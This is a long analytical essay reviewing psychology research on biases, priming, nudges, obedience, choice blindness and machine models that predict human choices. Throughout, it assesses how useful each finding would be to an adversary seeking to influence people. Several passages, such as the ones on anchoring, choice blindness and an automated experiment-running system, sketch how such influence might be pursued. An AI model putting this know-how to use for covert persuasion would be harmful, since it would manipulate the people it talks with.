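People can plainly see anchors and frames. In the 1990s and 2000s, psychologists reported that cues people barely noticed could change their behaviour or their politics, which looked much more like a covert exploit. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) reported that students walked more slowly down the corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle".

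Many Labs tested two effects of this type. For the first, American participants estimated the time of day in four photographs and then answered political questions. Half of them saw a US flag in two of the photographs. The original study had found that the flag made people more conservative (d = 0.50). For the second effect, the original study had found that a faint picture of $100 bills behind a page of questions made people more supportive of the existing social system (d = 0.80). In the replications, the effects were d = 0.03 for the flag and d = −0.02 for the money. The researchers still found no effect when they looked only at people who did the priming task first, before other tasks could interfere. They also tested factors that the original flag researchers had suggested might determine whom the flag affects, and none made a noticeable difference.

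The original evidence was already weak. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.01 to 0.99 for the flag and 0.05 to 1.54 for the money, barely excluded zero. Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the walking study, timing people with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a second experiment they found some, after they had led the experimenters to expect it. Kahneman had told readers of his 2011 book that disbelief in such findings was not an option, but in 2017 he conceded that he had relied on studies too small to support them.

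Failures of this sort are common in psychology, not just in research on priming. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reported preregistered replications of 28 published findings, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the findings held up, and the median effect was d = 0.15, down from 0.60 in the original studies. The researchers did not choose the findings at random, so these figures are a rough guide at best. Still, when a study reports a surprising new way to influence people, the true effect is likely to be much smaller than the published one, and quite possibly zero.

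Flag and money priming effects have failed to replicate, which counts against the idea that a subtle cue can easily change someone's convictions. These failures don't rule out every unnoticed influence, since each replication tested one particular cue and outcome.

### From the laboratory to practice

Governments and companies have tried to apply the more reliable findings through nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or incentives. The standard example is making one option the default. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43.

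Six months later, the same journal published several objections, mostly about publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than failures. Analysts can estimate this bias because small studies reach statistical significance only when their effects look large. If small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, or if results just short of significance are suspiciously rare, some failures are probably missing. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) averaged estimates from many models of the bias, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. This reduced the estimated average effect to d = 0.04.

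Maier and colleagues' title is a little stronger than their results. They report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an average effect. For all nudges together the factor was close to 1, so the data were about equally probable either way. For nudges that only provide information, the data were about 34 times more probable if the average effect was zero. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11 and the data were mild evidence for a real effect. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, though they make an exception for a few techniques such as defaults.

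Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the average effect can be near zero even if some nudges work well. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 per cent of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative ones. They may exist, but the same data would also arise if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. In the models behind the two near-zero averages, the nudges that do work have a mean effect of 0.26 or 0.44.

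Those last two figures are somewhat suspect because they mostly restate how much the effects vary. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero always averages about 0.8 of its standard deviation, and Szaszi and colleagues note that some of the variation may itself come from uneven publication bias. The biggest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served larger portions and customers ate more. Replication Index attributes its size to a quirk of measurement and puts the effect on the calories in the whole meal at about 0.80. Larger portions reliably lead people to eat more, but this was easy to predict.

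The variation would still help an adversary, who would use only the nudges that work. But he would have to know which ones those are, and researchers have barely identified the conditions under which nudges succeed.

The cleanest test is *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which avoids the problem of missing studies by including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, even the failures. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

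More recent syntheses reach similar conclusions. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision skills, and found an average effect of 0.173, which fell to 0.063 after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies and found strong support for an average effect of zero. However, the evidence was inconclusive when they left out the models that treat larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias.

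### Are the errors sensible shortcuts?

Some psychologists think the whole programme has described human judgement unfairly. Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a shortcut should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities does well to guess that it is the larger, because large cities get mentioned more often. On this view, many laboratory errors come from using a good rule where it doesn't apply, or from questions in an unnatural format. One of his main pieces of evidence is that people do better on the Linda problem when they count women instead of judging probabilities.

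Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others in the resource-rational school also consider the effort that thinking takes. Suppose people estimate a quantity by starting from the number in front of them and adjusting it step by step, and each step halves the remaining error. After three steps, an eighth of the error is left. If a fourth step would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth, it is reasonable to stop, and the remaining error looks like anchoring.

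These accounts may be right about where biases come from, although *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, cautions that the rationales proposed for particular biases are plausible but not established. Even if they are right, the accounts give little protection against an adversary, because a shortcut can be the best available policy for ordinary situations and still fail badly in situations that someone has arranged. Choosing the familiar name works because fame and size usually go together, but an advertiser can buy fame. In the anchoring example, a starting point 80 units out leaves the person 10 units out, and one 800 units out leaves them 100 units out, so whoever supplies the starting number can choose both the size and the direction of the error.

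An error that comes from a sensible shortcut still counts as a weakness if the person wouldn't endorse the error on reflection. People might well endorse a general policy of not thinking too long about small matters, but they would hardly endorse an estimate once they learned that a rigged wheel had influenced it.

If people ration their mental effort, as the resource-rational account holds, they should think harder when more is at stake, and an adversary would find the biggest errors where they matter least. The evidence for this is mixed. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in experiments reported in 1974, but the sums that experimenters can offer are tiny compared with the stakes in a mortgage or career decision.

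### How useful the errors would be to an adversary

Anchoring comes closest to a good exploit. The effect is large and reliable, and the adversary can choose whether to push an estimate up or down. But it works best on quantities that people know little about, and changing someone's guess about the birth rate rarely changes how they spend their money. The asking price of a house is one of the few cases where an estimate directly affects a payment, and sellers were starting with high prices long before psychologists named the effect.

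Groups of people seem fairly alike in these errors. In the first Many Labs project, differences between the effects studied accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in results, and differences between the samples for about 0.5 per cent. An adversary who found a trick that worked in Florida could reasonably expect it to work in Poland, but not on a particular Pole, because groups can have the same average while their members react very differently.

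How long a nudge's effect lasts depends on the method. A default keeps working without repetition until somebody changes the setting. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the effects of repeated home energy reports fade by 10 to 20 per cent a year once the reports stop. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found that environmental nudges had significant effects for up to 60 days and more uneven results after that.

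None of these methods relies on an undiscovered weakness, so they support the middle claim only indirectly, by giving a figure that an undiscovered exploit would have to beat. The nudge units' figure of 1.4 percentage points is too low for that purpose, because it is an average over ordinary letters and forms and the claim concerns the best known methods.

This research does not support the strong claim. Hardly any of the experiments tested whether an input could overcome a firm resolve, and participants usually had no stake in the answer. Research on nudges comes somewhat closer to testing the claim because it deals with real choices. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people about a nudge does not make them less susceptible to it, so nudges don't seem to depend on secrecy. Their effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option that the nudge favours.

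## How often researchers were surprised by what they found

People who think the mind has undiscovered weaknesses often argue that psychologists have been surprised many times and will be surprised again. Nobody can check from memory how often they were surprised, because people who know a result tend to think they expected it. The best evidence comes from forecasts recorded by people who did not know the result.

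A forecaster can misjudge the size of an effect or not know that it exists. Only the second mistake makes an unanticipated exploit possible. Who was surprised also matters, because a result that astonishes the public may be familiar to a stage magician.

### Obedience

The best-known failed forecast in psychology concerns an experiment at Yale, reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963). Forty men thought they were joining a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards fell silent. If the teacher objected, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four increasingly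 firm prompts.

Milgram described the set-up in detail to 14 final-year psychology students and asked how many of 100 Americans would continue to 450 volts. Their answers ranged from zero to three and averaged 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that 40 psychiatrists were even less accurate than the students, predicting full obedience from about one person in 800.

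Later forecasters came much closer. Blass describes a study in which Mixon (1971) read people the method section of Milgram's paper. On average, the men predicted that 44 per cent would obey fully and the women 34 per cent. Mixon also moved the share of people who expected complete obedience from zero to 90 per cent by changing how clearly the description implied that the learner was in danger. He argued that forecasters had pictured a more dangerous situation than the participants thought they were in, since the experimenter had assured participants that the shocks would do no permanent damage. This may explain much of the surprise. But people also underestimated obedience after watching or acting out a session in which the teacher gave every shock, predicting a rate of only about 11.5 per cent. The researcher had told them that the shocks were potentially dangerous, so this result doesn't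 rule out Mixon's explanation.

Researchers also dispute whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all of them did, and that on average they rated the last shocks 13.4 on a 14-point pain scale. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, re-examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) quotes Perry as saying that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter, and that most participants across the experiments did defy him. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience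 experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports a separate analysis with similar results.

However, many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and they would have had little reason to if they were sure the experiment was a sham. Many were probably unsure. If so, 65 per cent overstates how many people would seriously hurt a stranger on request, though the true figure is very likely still far above the students' forecast.

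Blass found that obedience in the standard versions of the experiment ranged from 28 to 91 per cent, with no trend between 1963 and 1985. Researchers now stop the experiment much earlier for ethical reasons. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Polish study of 80 volunteers in which 88 per cent obeyed a female professor, and 90 per cent a male one, up to the tenth switch, where the test ended. The tenth switch on Milgram's panel was 150 volts, and his colleagues had expected some people to go further than that. This partial replication confirms that people obey, but it can't test the part of the result that forecasters got wrong.

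Researchers still disagree about why the participants obeyed. The usual explanation is that they trusted the science. But Petrova's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that, across 136 recordings, fully obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences. Most often, they read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. Participants who eventually quit had broken the procedure in only 30.6 per cent of theirs.

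The surprise was the size of the effect. It was already known that people will hurt others on orders, and Milgram opened his paper with the Nazi death camps. But the people he asked to predict his results underestimated how far ordinary volunteers would go when a stranger in a technician's coat gave the orders.

Milgram's method comes closer to supporting the strong claim than any of the judgement experiments. It made most people do what someone else had chosen, and Milgram later wrote that many of them felt they ought to stop. But they had not decided beforehand whether they would obey such orders, and the shocks they were told to give rose by 15 volts at a time, yet about a third still refused to continue.

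Knowing about the effect may give little protection. In a study by Shelton (1982), which Blass describes, 24 people read a detailed summary of the obedience experiments and then played the experimenter. The "teacher" they supervised was an actor who grew distraught and begged to stop. All but two participants made the teacher continue to 450 volts.

### What people expect to notice

People are also poor at predicting their own attention. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. In the standard demonstration, by Simons and Chabris (1999), people counted the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. When the same researchers surveyed the American public in 2011, about 78 per cent agreed that people generally notice unexpected things in view, even while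 attending to something else.

Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed between one view and the next. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change blindness*, say that most people confidently expect to notice if a stranger they are talking to is replaced by someone else during a brief interruption. In the experiments, half of the participants missed such changes. Levin, Momen and colleagues (2000) documented this overconfidence by describing specific changes to people and asking whether they would notice them. Most said yes, even for changes that hardly anyone had detected. Later experiments found the same overconfidence in people who watched videos of the changes in real time.

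Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) identified part of the reason in *Change blindness blindness*. Participants missed more changes when nobody had told them to look for any, especially in complex scenes, but people predicted they would do equally well either way. This error would help an adversary, because targets are normally not looking for changes.

People can also fail to notice when the outcome of their own decision is changed, an effect called choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. The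 total rose to at most 26 per cent when it included swaps they claimed in interviews afterwards to have noticed.

People explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they explained their real ones. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants whether they would notice the swaps in a hypothetical experiment of the same kind. Of those who had just missed all three swaps, 84 per cent said they would.

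Shoppers made the same mistake with jam and tea. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched the samples at a supermarket tasting stall, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) ran a more serious test, with political opinions. They altered people's questionnaire answers to make them appear to have taken the opposite side, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had argued for the false answer.

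That makes choice blindness a fairly good exploit, because the experimenter picks the direction of the effect and the effect outlasts the session. But it requires control over the record of what a person chose, and half the political changes failed. Johansson and colleagues also think most participants would have spotted the swapped faces immediately if told to watch for swaps.

These effects were probably not unanticipated in the strict sense. The swap was a conjuring method, and conjurors who used it almost certainly knew that audiences miss such things. In the 1970s the psychologist Ulric Neisser had already shown that people following a ball game can overlook a woman walking through it with an umbrella. Conjurors may not have known how readily people defend a choice they never made, but Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often invent the reasons they give for their behaviour.

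### Effects found by accident

Some effects did surprise researchers. For a study of how infants perceive speech, Harry McGurk and John MacDonald (1976) dubbed the sound "ba" onto a film of a person saying "ga", and heard "da" themselves. Tangen, Murphy and Thompson (2011) found the flashed face distortion effect while preparing photographs of faces, lined up at the eyes, for another experiment. When they skimmed through the photographs quickly, ordinary faces began to look grotesque. The effect is strong, works on most people and needs only a slideshow, but apparently no one had described it before 2011.

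Discoveries like these are good evidence for the weak claim because they show that strong, easily produced effects can go unnoticed for a long time. They also fit the expectation that undiscovered weaknesses involve new kinds of input, since few people before computers could have flashed aligned faces at someone several times a second. An adversary could do little with either effect. The cartoon that caused seizures in hundreds of Japanese children in 1997 did far more harm, but doctors already knew that flashing lights could trigger seizures.

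### Experts forecasting many results at once

Famous experiments are a biased sample for judging how often researchers are surprised. Milgram's result is famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong, and experiments that turn out as expected get less attention. A fairer test is to choose a set of experiments before anyone knows the results and ask experts to forecast all of them.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared experts' forecasts of an experiment with its actual results. Nearly 10,000 people had ten minutes to press two keys alternately as often as they could. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 18 conditions, which included various rates of pay, a donation to charity and a message about how well others had done. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast the other fifteen. The average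 of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Senior and widely cited academics did no better than others, and non-experts ranked the conditions about as well as experts did.

The experts did make some mistakes. A sizeable share expected a tiny payment to make people work less than no payment would, as some well-known earlier studies had suggested, but it made them work more. These experts believed in an effect that was absent, whereas the claim about undiscovered exploits needs real effects that experts failed to anticipate.

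Experts are also fairly good at predicting which published findings will replicate. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them replicated. Before the results came in, other researchers bet on each experiment. Their bets implied almost exactly that success rate, and they mostly picked the right studies. Many scientists evidently doubted the surprising results that later failed, so a published result that seems surprising, such as the priming effects that did not replicate, does not always surprise the field.

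Forecasters have done worse at predicting the results of megastudies, which test many interventions side by side on one very large group. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 54 programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, on about 61,000 people. The best one offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best, and expected far larger benefits than they delivered. In a second megastudy, Milkman and colleagues (2022) sent pharmacy patients 22 different sets of text messages about flu vaccination. Neither experts nor the public predicted the most effective set, which told patients twice that a vaccine was waiting for them.

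These failures do not mean that forecasters overlooked a powerful influence. The vaccination messages raised uptake by an average of 2 percentage points, and most differed from each other by less than that. Picking the best of 22 nearly equal messages is hard even for someone who understands people very well, and part of the ranking is luck. If anything, people tend to overestimate how much such interventions will do. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of their nudge-unit trials, most forecasters predicted effects that were too large, although experienced nudge practitioners were close.

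### Forecasts by language models

Language models can now make forecasts of this kind cheaply. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, containing 476 effects. GPT-4 simulated the answers of people in each condition. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear match. GPT-4 predicted the effects at least as accurately as human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that the model could not have seen in training.

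If a model trained mostly on ordinary text can predict the results this well, the results contain few surprises. That is fairly strong evidence about short messages in surveys, the usual way to test persuasion. Field experiments seem harder to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 per cent accuracy on 319 economics experiments, but performance was very uneven. Many of those experiments were already published, so a model may have memorised some of the results.

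A third comparison gives more support to the idea that undiscovered exploits exist. Luo and colleagues (2025) gave neuroscientists two versions of a recent abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was genuine. The experts were right 63 per cent of the time and language models 81 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models must have used clues in the existing literature or in the abstracts themselves that the experts had not fully used. Language models may therefore be able to predict some results that surprise researchers, and an adversary with such a model could anticipate effects that no human has described.

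In all these tests, forecasters estimate the results of experiments that somebody has already thought of. Their accuracy shows how well people predict the size of a proposed effect, but it is very weak evidence about effects that nobody has proposed. Hundreds of such effects could exist even if every forecast were correct.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Statisticians have a method for estimating the undiscovered part of a collection from the discovered part. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German ciphers. If a search has produced N finds, and n₁ kinds have turned up exactly once, then

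chance that the next find is a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

If we remove one find at random, the probability that no other find of its kind remains is n₁/N. The next find compares with the whole list in almost the same way as the removed find compares with the rest, so the probability that it will be of a new kind is about n₁/N.

Suppose independent teams look for ways to sway people and report 200 findings, many of them duplicates (the numbers are invented). If the findings cover 60 different tricks and 12 of these were reported only once, the chance that the next finding is a new trick is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. If they cover 110 tricks and 80 of these were reported only once, the chance is about 40 per cent. In the first case, the teams have nearly exhausted what their kind of search can find.

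A related formula by Anne Chao (1984) gives a rough lower limit on the number of kinds of trick not yet seen, n₁²/(2n₂), where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n₂ the number seen exactly twice. The limit is 8 if 12 kinds have been seen once and 9 twice, and 200 if 80 have been seen once and 16 twice.

Another way to estimate the total number of flaws is to see how often separate teams find the same ones. If one team finds 40 flaws, a second finds 50, and 4 are on both lists (again invented numbers), the second team has found a tenth of the first team's flaws. If the teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the second team has probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, so the total is about 500, ten times the 50 it found.

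Software security researchers have measured how often different parties independently find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. This small overlap suggests that a great many flaws remain, or that different parties look in different places. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in widely used software such as browsers, and found that a second party independently discovered between 15 and 20 per cent of them within a year. RAND's figure may be lower partly because its exploits came from a private stockpile, whose owners would keep the ones that others were slow to find.

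### Why nobody can yet do this for biases

To apply either method to the mind, researchers would need to agree on what counts as one weakness. Popular lists of cognitive biases have well over a hundred entries, many of which overlap. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) argue that many of the best-known biases come from a few basic beliefs, such as "I am good", combined with a tendency to process information in ways that fit existing beliefs. If a list splits anchoring into five biases instead of counting it as one, it will contain more kinds seen only once, and so will give a higher estimate of how many are still undiscovered.

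The formula also assumes that each find is a random draw, which isn't true of psychologists' finds. Journals reward novelty, so a researcher who meets a known bias again rarely reports it as a find, and a researcher who studies anchoring on purpose has not discovered it independently. Comparing psychologists with practitioners runs into the same problem, because psychologists often get their ideas from practitioners, as Johansson and colleagues did with the card trick. Salesmen or conjurors already knew many of psychology's findings, but that would suggest few weaknesses remain undiscovered only if the two groups had searched separately.

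False discoveries raise the estimate, because an effect that appeared once and never again looks the same as a real but rare kind of trick. Many published effects have failed to replicate. If half of the 80 tricks seen once in the invented example were statistical flukes, removing them would lower the chance of a new find from 40 per cent to 25 per cent.

Even with clean data, Good's formula would apply only to more searching of the same kind. An adversary who used new kinds of input would be drawing from a different collection. The formula also counts the kinds found without measuring their strength, so it can't be used to test the middle claim.

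## How well human behaviour can be predicted

An adversary needs some idea of how a target will respond to whatever he might try, but he does not need a complete list of human weaknesses. Some models now predict people's choices in many laboratory tasks better than psychologists' theories do. How much such models would help him depends on how predictable people are, and on whether a model that predicts ordinary behaviour accurately remains accurate when someone is trying to steer that behaviour.

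### The noise ceiling

A person may answer the same question differently when asked again, and different people may give different answers. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. The limit is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose people choose between two options, face the same choice again after forgetting their first answer, and repeat themselves 80 per cent of the time. The ceiling may look as if it must be 80 per cent, but it can be higher. If a person picks their favoured option with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability

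p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one they favour with probability p, independently each time. The chance that they make the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.8 when p is about 0.89. A perfect model would always predict the favoured option, so it would be right about 89 per cent of the time. The person's own earlier choice would predict the later one only 80 per cent of the time, because the earlier choice was sometimes a slip.

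The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in certain questions. If people always answer 60 per cent of the questions the same way and answer the rest at random, they still repeat their choices 80 per cent of the time, but no model can predict more than 80 per cent of those choices correctly. A repeat rate of 80 per cent therefore puts the ceiling between 80 and 89 per cent.

Differences between people also limit a model's accuracy if it can't tell those people apart. If 70 per cent of people always choose tea and the rest always choose coffee, a model with no information about the individual is right at most 70 per cent of the time, but a model given what each person drank yesterday could be right every time. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to a particular set of information. A limit on accuracy estimated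 from a short survey therefore doesn't apply to an adversary who has read years of someone's messages.

### Choices between gambles

For almost 300 years, economists and psychologists have been building theories of how people choose between gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested these theories on 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in any earlier data set. Each problem offered two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities.

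They fitted neural networks to most of the problems and tested them on the rest. Some networks had to follow an existing theory and could learn only what it left unspecified. In expected utility theory, for example, people weight the subjective value of each payoff by its probability, so the network learned only how subjective value depends on the payoff. The least constrained network could use any pattern in the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles.

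The expected-utility network picked the more popular gamble in 81.41 per cent of problems. A network for prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities, did so in 82.33 per cent, and the least constrained network in 84.81 per cent. These scores measure only whether a network predicted the majority's choice, so it gets full credit for a problem even if 45 per cent of people chose the other gamble.

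The least constrained network did better mainly because it let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory on these data, so the network had captured regularities that theorists had missed. But psychologists already knew that context affects choice (as in the decoy effect), and removing every theoretical constraint improved on an eighteenth-century theory by less than 4 percentage points. If people had a large undiscovered quirk in how they respond to ordinary gambles, the improvement should have been larger. However, the network could learn only from payoffs and probabilities, so the result is not evidence about quirks that depend on wording or on who is offering the gamble.

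### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, covered more than one type of task. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people, into text. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means they trained the finished model further on this new data, and called the result Centaur.

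To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants and measured the probability it gave to each choice these people made. The score is the average of −ln(probability), so lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56, and Llama without fine-tuning 0.58. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur scored better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

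The comparison was a little unfair to the older models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately, whereas here one set of parameters had to fit everyone. But Centaur also beat the older models when Binz and colleagues gave a familiar task a new story or added a third option to a task with two. It also predicted behaviour better than plain Llama in logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

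Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a pattern in people's choices that existing theories had missed. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. According to one candidate theory, they pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only in a tie. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this theory did not, and found that people had sided with the best expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised theory, in which people weigh the two rules against each other, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

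An adversary could use the same method to find habits of mind that nobody has described, which somewhat supports the weak claim. In this case, though, the method found a blend of two shortcuts that psychologists already knew about.

### Did Centaur learn shortcuts?

Critics suspect that Centaur learned shortcuts for passing its test. If people in some task tend to repeat their last answer, a model can score well by always predicting a repeat, without using anything else about the task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, one of the critics, Nai Ding, explains that people may not notice this problem if the training and test data contain the same shortcuts.

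Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When it was given only the person's earlier choices, it beat them on two. It did worse without the real instructions, so it made some use of them.

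Oh and Gobet (2026) answered much of this criticism in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, an August 2026 study of smaller models. They trained fourteen models on Centaur's data and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed or replaced. Without instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing. They lost all of it when the researchers replaced what participants had seen, and the outcomes of their choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". These models apparently make little use of instructions but depend heavily on what happened in the experiment.

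Oh and Gobet also found that a model's size hardly matters for predicting behaviour in familiar experiments. With suitable training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. The eight models they compared most closely typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 58 to 60 per cent. This looks like the limit set by randomness in people's choices, although the training method may be limiting the models instead. On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models gave the actual choice a probability of 36 to 45 per cent, and the larger ones did better. Only three of the fourteen models with this training beat the best model without it. An adversary could therefore predict behaviour in familiar tasks with a model that runs on a laptop, but would need a much larger one for new situations, and even that might not be good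 enough.

Namazova and colleagues found a different problem, which matters more to anyone who wants to practise on a simulated person. A model that predicts only the next choice has the person's real choices so far to correct its errors, but when it has to produce the whole sequence alone, its errors can build up. In one of their tests, one option paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swapped after 50 turns. People normally notice and switch options within several turns, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never did.

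In a task where people explore more when they have more turns left, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. But Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur the way it affects people.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that predicting behaviour does not make Centaur a theory of cognition. This objection wouldn't matter to an adversary, who needs only the predictions.

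### A system that runs its own experiments

Centaur learned from experiments that people had designed. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that designs its own experiments. They gave it a classic question, which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random, and four theories adapted from the literature.

One agent writes candidate theories as short programs. Another picks the pairs of sequences that would best distinguish between the theories, and a third builds a web page and recruits paid volunteers. A critic agent then looks for differences between the volunteers' answers and the best theory's predictions, and the system writes new theories to account for them. Each of three separate runs had three rounds, with 40 people per round. Collecting the data for a round took between 25 and 48 minutes.

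By comparing one half of the participants with the other, the researchers estimated that a theory could explain at most 80 per cent of the variance (the noise ceiling). The system's best theory explained 66 per cent of the variance, or about 83 per cent of the explainable part. The best of the original four theories explained 70 per cent of the explainable part. In one of the runs, however, the improvement was slight.

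The researchers also simulated participants who followed rules no psychologist would expect, such as judging a sequence more random the more heads it has, and the system recovered these rules accurately. It can evidently find a strange pattern if the pattern is simple and really exists. With real people, its best theory refined an idea from 1972, that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness.

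AUTO-PSYCH weakens the argument that feedback from people is too slow for an automated search. An adversary could build a similar system to search for ways to influence people instead of ways to understand them, though with groups of 40 people it would detect only large effects.

### Individual lives

Predictions about the course of people's lives are much worse. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). In the challenge, 160 teams used rich data from a long-running study of children and their families to predict six life outcomes. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

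Raw accuracy would have hidden this failure. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6 per cent of the training cases involved an eviction. A model that always predicted no eviction would have been right about 94 per cent of the time without identifying any of the evictions.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). An earlier version of their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes three sources of error: some important events happened after the researchers had collected their data, some facts were measurable but missing from the data, and the survey recorded other facts too coarsely.

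An adversary may suffer less from all three. Someone who talks to a person every day can learn things that a survey leaves out. Other events also have little time to interfere if he is predicting how the person will react to a message in the next minute. The Challenge is good evidence against plans that depend on predicting years of someone's life, but only weak evidence about short-term influence.

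### Why prediction is not control

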